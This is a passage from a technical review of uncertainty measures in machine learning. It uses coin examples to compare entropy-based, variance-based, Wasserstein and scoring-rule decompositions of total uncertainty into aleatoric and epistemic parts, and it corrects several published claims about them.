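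Weakening A3 removes the contradiction but does not help the critics. Weak A3 requires the trick coin's total uncertainty to be at least as high as the unknown coin's, and A2 requires it to be no higher, so the two must be equal. Wimmer and colleagues' own conditions therefore imply the tie they complain about. Every Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1 must also share this value, because its spread lies between those of the two coins. A measure could satisfy A2 and weak A3 and still give the fair coin a lower total, which entropy does not do. But a measure that gave the unknown coin a higher total than the trick coin, as the complaint about substantial knowledge seems to require, would violate even weak A3.

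The contradiction follows from the definitions in a few lines, yet the papers that build on these conditions do not seem to state it. Several of them steer around it. In their work on variance-based measures, Sale and colleagues keep A2 on the list but remark that it is controversial and hard to satisfy in general. Their own epistemic measure satisfies strict A3, so it was bound to fail A2. (They also state that all three of their measures satisfy strict A3 where it applies, but the proof covers only the epistemic one. Their total, like entropy, depends only on the mean, so it cannot satisfy the strict version.)

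A separate 2023 paper by Sale and colleagues, on measures based on distances between distributions, revises the list of conditions. Among distributions with no aleatoric uncertainty, it assigns the highest epistemic uncertainty to the even mixture of certainties, and it notes that this departs from Wimmer and colleagues. The total must still be maximal for the uniform Q, but the spread condition now covers only epistemic uncertainty. The revised conditions are consistent, but they no longer require the total to respond to spread, and entropy's failure to do so was the original objection to it.

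More recent work follows the same pattern. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) applies its spread condition to epistemic uncertainty alone and acknowledges that some mean-preserving spreads lower its measure of total uncertainty. In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) propose an epistemic measure that satisfies strict A3. With two outcomes, it equals 1/2 for the trick coin and 1/6 for the unknown coin, so it violates A2. They describe this violation as inherited from mutual information, but it would have appeared whatever measure they had started from.

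The contradiction also undermines one criticism of a rival to entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues proposed a total that grows with the spread of Q, and Sale and colleagues criticize this total for being highest at the even mixture of certainties instead of the uniform Q. Any total that rises with every mean-preserving spread must have this feature.

However, the differential entropy of Q itself (the version of entropy for continuous quantities) ranks the three Bernoulli examples as Wimmer and colleagues would like. For a Q that is uniform on an interval of width w, it equals log₂ w. It is 0 for the unknown coin and −1.32 bits for an interval of width 0.4, wherever the interval lies, and it falls without limit as Q concentrates on the trick coin's two points. This suggests that the intuitions behind the examples concern uncertainty about θ alone. Differential entropy would not work as a measure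 of total uncertainty, because it can be negative, it gives the fair coin and the trick coin the same value, and it changes if we describe the coin by its odds instead of its probability.

### How the two parts fare

The conditions also apply to mutual information, as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and to expected entropy, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. These are the results once we correct some errors in the literature:

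| Condition | Entropy of the average (total) | Mutual information (epistemic) | Expected entropy (aleatoric) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0: never negative | holds | holds | holds |
| A1: zero when θ is known | does not apply | holds | does not apply |
| A2: maximal for uniform Q | holds, with many ties | fails | does not apply |
| A3: spread never lowers it | holds | holds | does not apply |
| A3, strict: spread always raises it | fails | holds | does not apply |
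| A4: shift to the centre never lowers it | holds if the mean moves straight to the centre | does not apply | can fail |
| A5: unchanged by a shift | does not apply | fails | does not apply |

The most important correction is to Proposition 4, where Wimmer and colleagues' example fails to show that mutual information violates A3. The example starts with a Q split evenly between 0.45 and 0.95 and moves to the uniform Q. This lowers the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, so it is not a mean-preserving spread and A3 does not apply. Mutual information also rises, from 0.242 to 0.279 bits, as they wanted. They may have made the mistake because they expect epistemic uncertainty to grow when Q covers a larger range and "more hypotheses are deemed likely", which again depends on how many candidates there are.

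Sale and colleagues, among them Wimmer, later wrote that the claim seems to be incorrect and proved that a mean-preserving spread never lowers mutual information. Entropy is strictly concave, so spreading any candidate around its old value lowers the average entropy. For example, if a candidate θ = 0.5 splits into 0.4 and 0.6, its entropy of 1 bit is replaced by an average of 0.971 bits. The entropy of the average stays the same. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average entropy, so it increases whenever the candidates actually spread, and it satisfies both versions of A3. Toure and Stephens still repeat in 2026 that mutual information violates the strict version even with two outcomes, and present their own measure as an improvement in this respect.

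Mutual information fails A2 because it is higher for the trick coin than for the unknown coin. Wimmer and colleagues find the unknown coin's 0.279 bits too low for a learner that has seen no data, and suggest that mutual information measures conflict among hypotheses more than ignorance. That description seems fair, but given the contradiction, it also applies to every epistemic measure that satisfies strict A3.

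A5 does fail, but by much less than it appears to in print. Wimmer and colleagues give mutual information of 0.04 bits for the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.08 bits for the one from 0.45 to 0.85, which would mean that shifting the interval doubles the epistemic uncertainty. Recomputing the integrals gives the following values.

| Uniform Q on | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
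|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.722 | 0.654 | 0.068 |

The value rises by about a tenth, and it comes close to doubling only when the interval reaches the end of the scale. The direction of the change is as they reported, and they object to it separately. They argue that if location matters at all, epistemic uncertainty should be greater for the interval centred on 1/2, as total and aleatoric uncertainty are.

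An approximation that Toure and Stephens derive shows where the effect comes from. For a yes/no outcome it puts mutual information, in bits, close to

Var(θ) / (2 ln 2 × θ̄(1 − θ̄))

All three intervals have the same variance, but the denominator shrinks as the mean approaches 0 or 1. Toure and Stephens think this is an advantage. The variance of a probability whose mean is 0.01 can never exceed 0.0099, however much the models disagree, so a measure based on variance alone barely reflects disagreement about rare outcomes. Suppose two models put the probability of a disease at 0 and 0.02, and two others put it at 0.49 and 0.51. The first pair disagree about whether the patient could have the disease at all, while the second pair hardly disagree. Under A5 both pairs must have the same epistemic uncertainty, though a doctor seems to have little reason to prefer a measure that treats them alike.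 Mutual information is 0.010 bits for the first pair and 0.0003 bits for the second.

A4 gets less attention in these papers, and its definition needs care. Wimmer and colleagues count any shift as a move towards the centre if it reduces the sum of the absolute differences between the mean and the centre. With three outcomes, this includes a move from known probabilities of 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 to known probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which lowers the entropy from 1.224 bits to 1. That drop should not count against Shannon's formula. Sale and colleagues repaired the definition by requiring the mean to move along the straight line to the centre, so that its entropy always rises.

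Expected entropy can still fall under the repaired definition. Suppose θ is 0.27 with probability 0.8 and 0.9 with probability 0.2, and add 0.1 to both values. The mean moves from 0.396 to 0.496, almost to 0.5, but the expected entropy drops slightly, from 0.767 to 0.761 bits, because the higher value of θ is now 1, which makes heads certain. A4 is therefore doubtful as a rule for lopsided distributions, though it is reasonable for symmetric ones.

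### Whether the two parts can be added

Wimmer and colleagues also question adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total. In their example, a learner has no data about a coin flip. Total uncertainty should then be at its maximum, and so should epistemic uncertainty, since the learner could not know less about θ. The measures used for these, entropy and mutual information, both have a maximum of 1 bit, so if the total is the sum of its parts, the aleatoric part has to be 0. But the coin might be fair, in which case its true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. They generalize this in Proposition 5, which states that if total and epistemic uncertainty both start at their maximum and are on the same scale, the total cannot be the sum of the epistemic part and a positive aleatoric part.

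They suggest several solutions. One is to treat the total minus the epistemic part as a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty, which the bound approaches as data accumulate. Another is to let the total be smaller than the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts. A third is to give up the common scale, as Hüllermeier, Destercke and Shaker did in 2022 for sets of probability distributions, where the epistemic part can be twice as large as the aleatoric part.

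The proposition is valid, but it does not show that the standard sum is wrong. It assumes that epistemic uncertainty is maximal for a learner without data, which is half of A2, and mutual information is not maximal for a learner who starts from a uniform Q. In that case the aleatoric part is 0.721 bits and the epistemic part is 0.279, which add up to 1 bit without inconsistency, as Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge. Mutual information reaches 1 bit only for the trick coin, where an aleatoric part of 0 is correct. The sum becomes inconsistent only if we assign maximal epistemic uncertainty to a Q that allows for chance.

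The argument also takes the aleatoric part to be the true aleatoric uncertainty, the entropy of the actual θ. The learner can only estimate this, because no formula that uses only Q can determine it. Wimmer and colleagues ask what justifies adding such an estimate to a measure of the learner's ignorance. One answer is that if uncertainty is measured as expected loss, both terms are expected losses, in the same units and computed from the same Q. This answer will satisfy only those who accept expected loss as the right measure of uncertainty.

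Their argument about how the total should behave during learning is stronger. They expect it to start high and come down to the true aleatoric uncertainty from above, but entropy need not do this. For the unknown coin, the total starts at 1 bit. After one head, the averaged prediction for heads is 2/3 and the total falls to 0.918 bits, which is below the true value if the coin is fair. If the next toss is a tail, the total returns to 1 bit, even though the learner now knows more about the coin than before the first toss. Averaged over all the results the learner considers possible, entropy falls or stays level, but it can rise in any single run. Entropy correctly measures how hard the next toss is to predict here, but it does not measure how much the learner still has to find out.

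### The reply that the conditions constrain the loss

Alamri, Caprio and Brown respond to the objection in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*. (Caprio also co-wrote the 2023 paper that revised the conditions.) They argue that because uncertainty measures follow from the choice of a proper loss, the conditions are really constraints on the geometry of that loss, meaning the way it determines how far apart two probability distributions are.

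Their derivation begins with an unusual expected loss, in which a candidate θ drawn from Q generates the outcome and the true distribution is scored as the forecast. They show that this loss, averaged over Q, is the sum of three terms. The first is the bias, which is the divergence between the averaged prediction and the truth. The second is the variance, which is the average divergence between the candidates and the averaged prediction. The third is the average of the candidates' own generalized entropies. With log loss, the variance is the mutual information and the third term is the expected entropy. Computing the bias requires knowing the truth, so the usual total includes only the other two terms.

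For any proper loss, those two remaining terms add up to the generalized entropy of the average. Alamri, Caprio and Brown therefore accept that the unknown coin and the trick coin get the same total, and use the split to capture the difference in shape.

They answer A2 similarly. The epistemic part is large when the candidates lie far from their average, and a wide range of candidates does not guarantee this. Many of the unknown coin's candidates are near the average of 1/2, while the trick coin's two candidates, 0 and 1, are as far from it as possible. They answer A5 by pointing out that the natural scale for a probability under log loss is its log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)). On this scale, the interval from 0.3 to 0.7 has a length of 1.69, and sliding it to run from 0.45 to 0.85 stretches it to 1.94, so the shift does not preserve its spread in the sense relevant to log loss. Under squared loss,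 equal distances in probability count equally, and A5 holds.

This is a good answer to A5, because changing the loss changes whether that condition is met, but it fits the other two conditions less well. No proper loss yields a total that satisfies strict A3, because every total of this kind depends only on the mean. No strictly proper loss, meaning one for which honest reporting is the only best policy, yields an epistemic part that satisfies A2, because the trick coin always gets a higher value than the unknown coin. These two conditions therefore give no reason to prefer one geometry over another. A critic who insists on strict A3 for the total rejects the idea that total uncertainty is the expected loss of the best forecast, so showing what follows from that idea will not persuade them.

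The claim that the split reflects the shape of the distribution over θ also needs a qualification. The bag with two bent coins, one landing heads with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, has an expected entropy of 0.722 bits and a mutual information of 0.278 bits, almost the same as the unknown coin's 0.721 and 0.279. Yet the forecaster who draws from the bag has narrowed θ to two values, while the forecaster with the unknown coin has ruled out nothing. The split depends on how far the candidates lie from the average, not on how many there are. It differs between the unknown coin and the trick coin because their candidates lie at different distances from the average. If Wimmer and colleagues are concerned about the number of hypotheses still open, the split does not resolve their objection.

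The distinction also disappears if the user stops treating the candidates as separate, as *Subjective Risk Decomposition* points out. Disagreement between networks is a separate term for someone who intends to use one network from an ensemble without knowing which. If they instead use the whole ensemble as a single predictor, the only term is the entropy of the average, which includes the disagreement. The total is the same in both cases.

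### A total that ignorance cannot change

A critic can accept all of this algebra and still object to calling the entropy total uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster is sure that a coin is fair because of a long record of tosses, then learns that the record belongs to another coin. The forecaster is now back to the unknown coin. The mutual information rises from 0 to 0.279 bits, as it should, but the expected entropy falls by the same amount, so the total remains 1 bit. If the total is supposed to include epistemic uncertainty, it seems perverse that it doesn't rise when the forecaster only loses knowledge. It also seems wrong for the expected entropy to fall, since losing the record cannot have made the coin any less random.

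Defenders can explain the fall in expected entropy. It is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the forecaster now has to allow for the possibility that the coin is heavily biased and so more predictable than a fair one. Wimmer and colleagues regard this dependence as a defect, since we learn little about the coin from an estimate that shifts with the learner's knowledge. But any estimate shifts with the knowledge it rests on, and the defenders' explanation is sound. It doesn't, however, answer the complaint about the name "total uncertainty". Entropy stays the same when the forecaster loses knowledge but the forecast doesn't change, so it is not a total of everything the forecaster does not know.

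The sensible response is to keep using the entropy of the average but call it "total uncertainty about the outcome", which describes it accurately. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the unknown coin and the trick coin are equally uncertain in that sense, so their main example would no longer be an objection. They would still lack a single number that adds ignorance of θ to uncertainty about Y. Constructing one requires deciding whether a forecaster with two extreme candidate values of θ is more ignorant than one with a range of moderate values, and the six conditions imply opposite answers.

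## Variance and error-rate measures, which also depend only on the average

Wimmer and colleagues listed the faults of the entropy-based measures but didn't offer replacements. In late 2023, an overlapping group of researchers published two papers that did, one using variance and the other using the distance to a fully certain prediction. Both papers cite the earlier criticism as their motive, but each still assigns the three coins the same total uncertainty.

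### Variance

Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, so that the outcome Y is a number, and let m be the mean of θ under Q. Then Y is 1 with probability m, and its variance is

Var(Y) = m(1−m)² + (1−m)m² = m(1−m)

In the variance paper, Sale and colleagues take this as the total uncertainty. Because the mean of θ² is m² + Var(θ), the mean of θ(1−θ) is m − m² − Var(θ), and the total therefore splits as

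m(1−m) = E[θ(1−θ)] + Var(θ)

The first term, the average variance of the toss when θ is known, serves as the aleatoric part. The second, the variance of θ, serves as the epistemic part. For the fair coin, the split is 1/4 = 1/4 + 0. For the unknown coin, the mean of θ² is 1/3, so the split is 1/4 = 1/6 + 1/12. For the trick coin, it is 1/4 = 0 + 1/4.

Variance is also an expected loss. A forecaster who announces r and incurs the loss (r − Y)² minimizes the expected loss by announcing m, which gives m(1−m). If θ were known, the expected loss would be θ(1−θ), so Var(θ) is the average extra loss from not knowing θ. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves the same identity for any forecaster who sees only a summary of the available information. The expected squared error rises by the mean squared difference between the best forecast from the summary and the best forecast from the full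 information.

Variance doesn't apply directly to an outcome with three or more categories, since categories are not numbers. Sale and colleagues treat each label as a separate yes/no question and add up the variances. Suppose two networks classify a scan. One assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to melanoma, lymphoma and lung cancer, and the other assigns 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The epistemic part of the variance is 0 for melanoma and 0.1225 for each of the other two labels. A doctor can see from this that the networks disagree only about lymphoma and lung cancer, which a single figure for the whole scan would not show.

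The variance paper also lets users weight the labels, because mistakes about some labels are more serious. Unequal weights move the point of greatest uncertainty away from equal probabilities. With three labels weighted 1, 1 and 2, total uncertainty is highest at probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The paper calls this a feature, which is reasonable because equal probabilities have no special standing when the labels matter unequally.

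### A theorem that cannot hold for the total

The main theorem of the variance paper states that both the total and the epistemic part satisfy strict A3, though only the epistemic part can. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that applies the label-by-label method to entropy as well as variance, partly corrects this. Both of its theorems still wrongly state strict A3 for the total, but their proofs treat the total correctly. The entropy proof shows that a spread leaves the total unchanged, and the variance proof shows that the total satisfies the weak version of A3.

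The same paper says that a low total indicates a "peaked" Q and that a wide, uninformative Q produces a high total. This is only partly correct. A forecaster can expect a very low loss only if Q is concentrated near certainty, but the fair coin's Q is as peaked as possible and still has the maximum total.

The variance paper also criticizes entropy for biasing the aleatoric estimate, because the two parts must add up to a capped total. Variance has the same fault, since its two parts must add up to m(1−m), which cannot exceed 1/4. If the unknown coin is fair, its true aleatoric uncertainty is 1/4, but the estimate is 1/6, or 67% of the true value. Expected entropy gives 72%.

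### Distance to a certain prediction

The second replacement uses the Wasserstein distance. We can picture Q as a heap of sand spread along the scale from 0 to 1. The distance between two heaps is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where the work of moving a grain is its mass times the distance it travels.

In the distance paper, Sale and colleagues define total uncertainty as the distance from Q to the nearest prediction that is certain of the outcome. With a yes/no outcome, this means piling all the sand at 1 (certain heads) or all of it at 0 (certain tails), whichever takes less work. A grain at θ travels 1 − θ to reach 1, so the work of moving the whole heap there is the average of 1 − θ, which is 1 − m. Moving it to 0 takes m. The total is the smaller of the two:

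total = min(m, 1−m) = 1 − max(m, 1−m)

For the fair coin, all the probability mass moves a distance of 1/2. For the trick coin, half the mass is already in place and the other half moves the full length of the scale, a distance of 1, so the average is 1/2. For the unknown coin, the mass moves every distance from 0 to 1, with an average of 1/2. The total is therefore 1/2 for all three coins.

With more outcomes, the distance between two first-level distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The distance from θ to certainty about outcome k is 1 − θ_k, which averages to 1 − θ̄_k. This average is smallest for the outcome with the largest averaged probability, so the total uncertainty is 1 minus that probability, which is the chance that the forecaster's best guess is wrong.

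The distance paper blames the problems with the entropy-based measures on the total and the epistemic part depending on Q only through its mean. The epistemic part depends on more than the mean, since mutual information is 0, 0.279 and 1 bit for three coins with the same mean. The total does depend only on the mean, but so does the paper's own total, and one of the proofs in the appendix relies on the fact that it "only depends on the mean". In the paper's three-outcome examples, its total reaches its maximum for a uniform Q, for a Q concentrated at the centre of the simplex and for a Q concentrated near the corners. The paper notes that the aleatoric and epistemic contributions differ between these cases, which is also what defenders of entropy say about the three coins.

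The tie arises because the work grows in proportion to the distance travelled, so the average work depends only on the average θ. A different distance-based measure could avoid the tie, since the paper's general definition of the Wasserstein distance also allows averaging the squared distances and taking the square root. The totals would then be 0.5 for the fair coin, 0.577 for the unknown coin and 0.707 for the trick coin. But this version would violate the paper's requirement that the total be highest for the uniform Q. Changing the distance between labels, which the paper also permits, would not break the tie. If confusing two serious diseases counts as a smaller error than missing both, the total becomes the expected loss of the best guess, which still depends only on the averaged prediction.

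### Parts that need not add up

The distance paper defines the two parts separately instead of subtracting one from the total to get the other. Aleatoric uncertainty is the distance to the nearest Q that puts all its mass on θ = 0 and θ = 1, as the trick coin's does. Each bit of mass moves to the nearer endpoint, so the average distance is E[min(θ, 1−θ)]. Epistemic uncertainty is the distance to the nearest Q that puts all its mass on a single θ. Moving the mass to the median minimizes the average distance, so this part is the average distance of θ from its median.

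For the three coins, the parts add up to the total, but in general they don't. When Q is uniform from 0.45 to 0.85, the aleatoric part is 0.344 and the epistemic part is 0.100. They sum to 0.444, but the total is 0.350. The sum can also be less than the total. If θ is 0 with probability 0.4 and 0.9 with probability 0.6, the parts are 0.06 and 0.36, which sum to 0.42, and the total is 0.46.

The paper's revised list of conditions requires only that neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic part exceed the total. This is one of the options Wimmer and colleagues had suggested, and it means the aleatoric estimate is no longer constrained by the need to keep the sum of the parts within the total. However, a user can no longer read the epistemic part as the share of the total that knowing θ would remove. For the interval from 0.45 to 0.85, a forecaster who calls heads expects to be wrong 35% of the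 time. If they knew θ, they would be wrong 34.4% of the time, a reduction of only 0.6 percentage points, not the 10 that a user might infer from the epistemic part.

The revised list also gives the most epistemic uncertainty to the trick coin, not the unknown coin. The distance measure agrees, assigning 1/2 to the trick coin, the highest value possible with two outcomes, and 1/4 to the unknown coin. The measure satisfies the weak version of the spread condition but not the strict one. For example, if θ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, splitting 0.2 into 0.1 and 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.7 and 0.9 spreads out the distribution but leaves the average distance from the median at 0.3.

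Another condition on the list, taken from Shannon entropy, is that the total uncertainty of independent predictions must equal the sum of their separate totals. The paper says that its measure satisfies this condition too, but it argues only that the total depends on the mean, which is not enough. For two independent fair coins, the best guess at the pair of results is wrong with probability 3/4, while the error probabilities for the separate coins are 1/2 each and add up to 1. Entropy does add up here, with 1 bit for each coin and 2 bits for the pair.

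### How location affects the epistemic part

By the critics' standards, both new epistemic measures improve most clearly on mutual information by satisfying A5, the condition on shifts. They satisfy it because adding a constant to θ changes neither its variance nor its average distance from the median. The last column of the table below gives a fourth epistemic measure, the expected reduction in wrong guesses from knowing θ.

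| Uniform Q on | Mutual information (bits) | Variance of θ | Distance to a single θ | Reduction in wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.043 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.068 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0 |

Sale and colleagues defend A5 by arguing that epistemic uncertainty should measure only how much the forecaster knows about θ, which they say is the same in all three rows. This makes sense if equal distances in θ always count equally, but less so for someone who wants to know how much learning θ would help. In the bottom row, every candidate favours heads, so someone who only has to call the toss would gain nothing from learning θ, while someone scored by log loss would gain more than in either of the other rows.

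### One family of measures, with a loss for each member

The variance paper ends with the suggestion that other losses could take the place of log loss and squared error. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, developed it, and Kotelevskii and Panov (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, reached much the same framework independently. The user picks a proper loss, whose generalized entropy h is the expected loss of the best forecast, and defines

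- total uncertainty as h(θ̄),
- aleatoric uncertainty as E_Q[h(θ)],
- epistemic uncertainty as the difference between them.

Log loss gives the entropy-based measures, and squared error gives the variance-based ones. (The Brier loss, the usual form of squared error for several labels, sums over all the labels, which doubles the figures for a coin.) Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, gives a total of 1 − max θ̄_k. This total and its aleatoric part match those in the distance paper, but the epistemic part is the reduction in wrong guesses, so the two parts sum to the total.

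Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper, as *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) notes. A forecaster who believes that heads has a probability of 0.6 has the same expected loss after reporting 0.9, because both numbers lead to the same guess. For the same reason, the epistemic part is unaffected by disagreement that leaves the most probable outcome unchanged. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.55 and another gives it 0.99, the mutual information is 0.241 bits and the zero-one epistemic part is 0. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, acknowledge this limitation but don't treat it as disqualifying, because they hold that no measure is best for every purpose and that the loss should suit the task.

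A proper loss can still give an unusable measure. Kotelevskii and Panov's table of losses includes one whose generalized entropy, for a yes/no outcome, is ln θ + ln(1−θ). This is −1.386 at θ = 1/2 and falls without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. The aleatoric part is therefore always negative, and for the trick coin it is minus infinity.

Kotelevskii and Panov also show where the dependence on the mean comes from. They start with the expected loss of a forecast when the true distribution is θ. Both the true distribution and the best forecast are unknown, so for each, one can either use the averaged prediction or draw candidates from Q and average the resulting losses. The choice for the true distribution doesn't affect the total, because expected loss is linear in θ. For the forecast, using the averaged prediction gives h(θ̄), while drawing from Q gives a total that depends on the whole of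 Q. The three coins therefore tie under every proper loss as long as the forecaster uses the averaged prediction, and separating them requires changing the forecast.

For yes/no outcomes, the usual replacements for entropy, m(1−m) and min(m, 1−m), rank second-level distributions by total uncertainty in the same order as entropy does, because all three measures rise as m approaches 1/2 from either side. An asymmetric loss, such as the one for missed tumours and unnecessary biopsies, can change the order, and so can having more than two outcomes. For example, an averaged prediction of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has higher entropy than one of (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), at 1.357 bits against 1, but a slightly lower Brier total, at 0.48 against 0.5, and a much lower chance of a wrong guess, at 0.3 against 0.5.

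The choice of loss has more effect on how the total divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. For the unknown coin, learning θ would remove 28% of the expected log loss, a third of the expected squared error and half of the expected wrong guesses. The table below also includes spherical loss, another of Kotelevskii and Panov's examples, which is 1 minus the ratio of the probability given to the actual outcome to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. Each split lists the aleatoric part first.

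| Loss or distance | Total for every coin | Fair coin | Unknown coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (entropy, in bits) | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0.721 + 0.279 | 0 + 1 |
| Squared error (variance) | 1/4 | 1/4 + 0 | 1/6 + 1/12 | 0 + 1/4 |
| Spherical loss | 0.293 | 0.293 + 0 | 0.188 + 0.105 | 0 + 0.293 |
| Zero-one loss (wrong guesses) | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 0 + 1/2 |
| Wasserstein distance | 1/2 | 1/2 + 0 | 1/4 + 1/4 | 0 + 1/2 |

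## Measures that use the whole second-level distribution

Pairwise cross-entropy and its epistemic part, pairwise divergence, give the three coins different values because they are defined for a forecaster who relies on a single candidate instead of the average. The differential entropy of Q measures how evenly Q spreads over θ, without regard to the outcome. It separates the unknown coin from the other two, but not the fair coin from the trick coin.

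| Coin | Entropy of the average | Pairwise cross-entropy | Pairwise divergence | Differential entropy of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1 bit | 1 | 0 | −∞ |
| Unknown | 1 bit | 1.443 | 0.721 | 0 |
| Trick | 1 bit | ∞ | ∞ | −∞ |

### One candidate predicts and another is true

Suppose a hospital has trained only one network. Another training run would have produced a somewhat different network, so we can treat its prediction θ′ as a draw from Q. The true distribution θ is unknown, and Q says how likely each candidate is to be the true one, so we can treat θ as a second, independent draw. If θ is true and the network announces θ′, the expected log loss is

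−Σ θ_k log₂ θ′_k = H(θ) + D(θ‖θ′)

The entropy H(θ) is the loss that even a perfect forecast would incur, and the divergence D(θ‖θ′) is the extra loss from announcing θ′ instead. Averaging over both draws gives the pairwise cross-entropy:

E[−Σ θ_k log₂ θ′_k] = E[H(θ)] + E[D(θ‖θ′)]

Schweighofer and colleagues proposed this total in 2023 as a replacement for the entropy of the average. The aleatoric part is still the expected entropy, and the epistemic part is the pairwise divergence, which Andrey Malinin had earlier discussed as a measure of how much ensemble members differ.

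Since θ and θ′ are independent, averaging over θ first leaves −Σ θ̄_k E[log₂ θ′_k]. For the fair coin, θ′ is always 1/2 and the loss is 1 bit. For the unknown coin, the average of −ln θ′ over the interval from 0 to 1 is 1, so the loss is 1/ln 2 = 1.443 bits. For the trick coin, the loss is infinite, because half the time θ′ gives probability 0 to the side that comes up.

Suppose the truth is equally likely to be any of the five networks' "cat" probabilities: 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The networks' expected losses are then 1.737, 1.322, 1, 1.322 and 1.737 bits. Their mean, 1.424 bits, is the pairwise cross-entropy. Predicting the average probability of 0.5 gives an expected loss of only 1 bit. In general, pairwise cross-entropy exceeds the entropy of the average by E[D(θ̄‖θ′)], called the reverse mutual information. The pairwise divergence is therefore the sum of the mutual information and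 the reverse mutual information. For the unknown coin, these are 0.279 and 0.443 bits, respectively.

Pairwise cross-entropy is the expected log loss of a single model drawn from Q. For the unknown coin, predicting with one such model instead of the average over Q raises the expected loss by 0.443 bits.

### Why the trick coin gets an infinite value

Log loss has no upper limit, so a single overconfident candidate can dominate the result. Suppose the fifth network gives "cat" a probability of one in a million instead of 0.1. The pairwise cross-entropy rises from 1.424 to 3.002 bits, while the entropy of the average falls only from 1 to 0.999 bits. The pairwise cross-entropy is infinite for a forecaster who is 99.9% sure that a coin is fair but allows a 0.1% chance that it has two heads. The unknown coin's pairwise cross-entropy is finite because its extreme candidates are rare enough. Values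 of θ′ below one in a million give an average log loss of about 21 bits when the coin lands heads, but they make up only a millionth of Q.

Sale and colleagues object that a measure without an upper limit has no interpretable range. The objection is fair, but the missing limit comes from log loss, not from pairing candidates. Under squared error, a randomly drawn forecast has an expected loss of m(1−m) + Var(θ), where m is the mean of θ. This loss is finite and differs for all three coins, at 1/4 for the fair coin, 1/3 for the unknown coin and 1/2 for the trick coin. Zero-one loss gives all three a value of 1/2, since any guess about a coin with a mean of 1/2 is wrong half the time.

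Sale and colleagues' other objection is that the total is not highest for the uniform Q. This applies to any total that rises with every mean-preserving spread. They leave open whether this total rises in that way, but it does whenever it is finite. Suppose a candidate at 0.5 splits into candidates at 0.4 and 0.6. For a coin with a mean of 1/2, the original candidate has an expected log loss of 1 bit as a forecast, while the two new ones average 1.029 bits. The loss rises because −log₂ θ′ is convex, so scattering θ′ around its old value always raises the average of −log₂ θ′.

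Schweighofer and colleagues defend ranking the trick coin above the unknown coin with the example of a machine that lights up red or green at the press of a button. If the machine always shows the same colour but nobody has tried it yet, Q is that of the trick coin. They concede that one could argue, from the principle of maximum entropy, that the uniform Q is the state of greatest ignorance. They reply that this argument concerns the parameter and not the output, and that what matters for the output is how much the candidates' predictions differ, not how many candidates there are. This position is consistent, and it is the opposite of the intuition behind Wimmer and colleagues' examples.

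Pairwise cross-entropy also separates two cases that the standard measures barely distinguish. The bag of two bent coins, with θ at 0.8 or 0.2, has almost the same expected entropy and mutual information as the unknown coin. Its pairwise cross-entropy is lower, at 1.322 bits compared with 1.443 for the unknown coin, because it contains no candidates near 0 or 1. But bending the coins further, to about 0.84 and 0.16, raises the bag's value to 1.443 bits too, even though it still holds only two candidates.

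### Nine measures from two choices

In 2024, Schweighofer and colleagues placed the entropy of the average and pairwise cross-entropy in a scheme of nine measures. In each, total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between a predictor and a stand-in for the unknown true distribution. The user can choose one fixed model, the averaged prediction, or a new model drawn from Q for each prediction to fill either role. A fixed model is a natural stand-in when, for example, a small language model drafts text and a larger one serves as the standard of comparison.

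Cross-entropy is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters. Log loss draws the outcome from the true distribution and scores the forecast. The published scheme instead draws the outcome from the predictor and measures how improbable it is under the stand-in for the truth. The table gives both versions in bits for the unknown coin. The fixed predictor gives a probability of 0.9 and the fixed stand-in gives 0.2.

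| Predictor | Stand-in for the truth | Published order | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Fixed model | 2.122 | 2.688 |
| Fixed model | Average | 1 | 1.737 |
| Fixed model | Fresh draw | 1.443 | 1.737 |
| Average | Fixed model | 1.322 | 1 |
| Average | Average | 1 | 1 |
| Average | Fresh draw | 1.443 | 1 |
| Fresh draw | Fixed model | 1.322 | 1.443 |
| Fresh draw | Average | 1 | 1.443 |
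| Fresh draw | Fresh draw | 1.443 | 1.443 |

Whether the average or a fresh draw stands in for the truth, a forecaster who announces the average expects to lose 1 bit under log loss, and one who relies on a freshly drawn model expects to lose 1.443 bits. So the entropy of the average suits a forecaster who averages, and pairwise cross-entropy suits one who uses a single sampled model. In the published order, the total is the same for both forecasters. It is the entropy of the average if the average stands in for the truth, and the pairwise cross-entropy if a fresh draw does.

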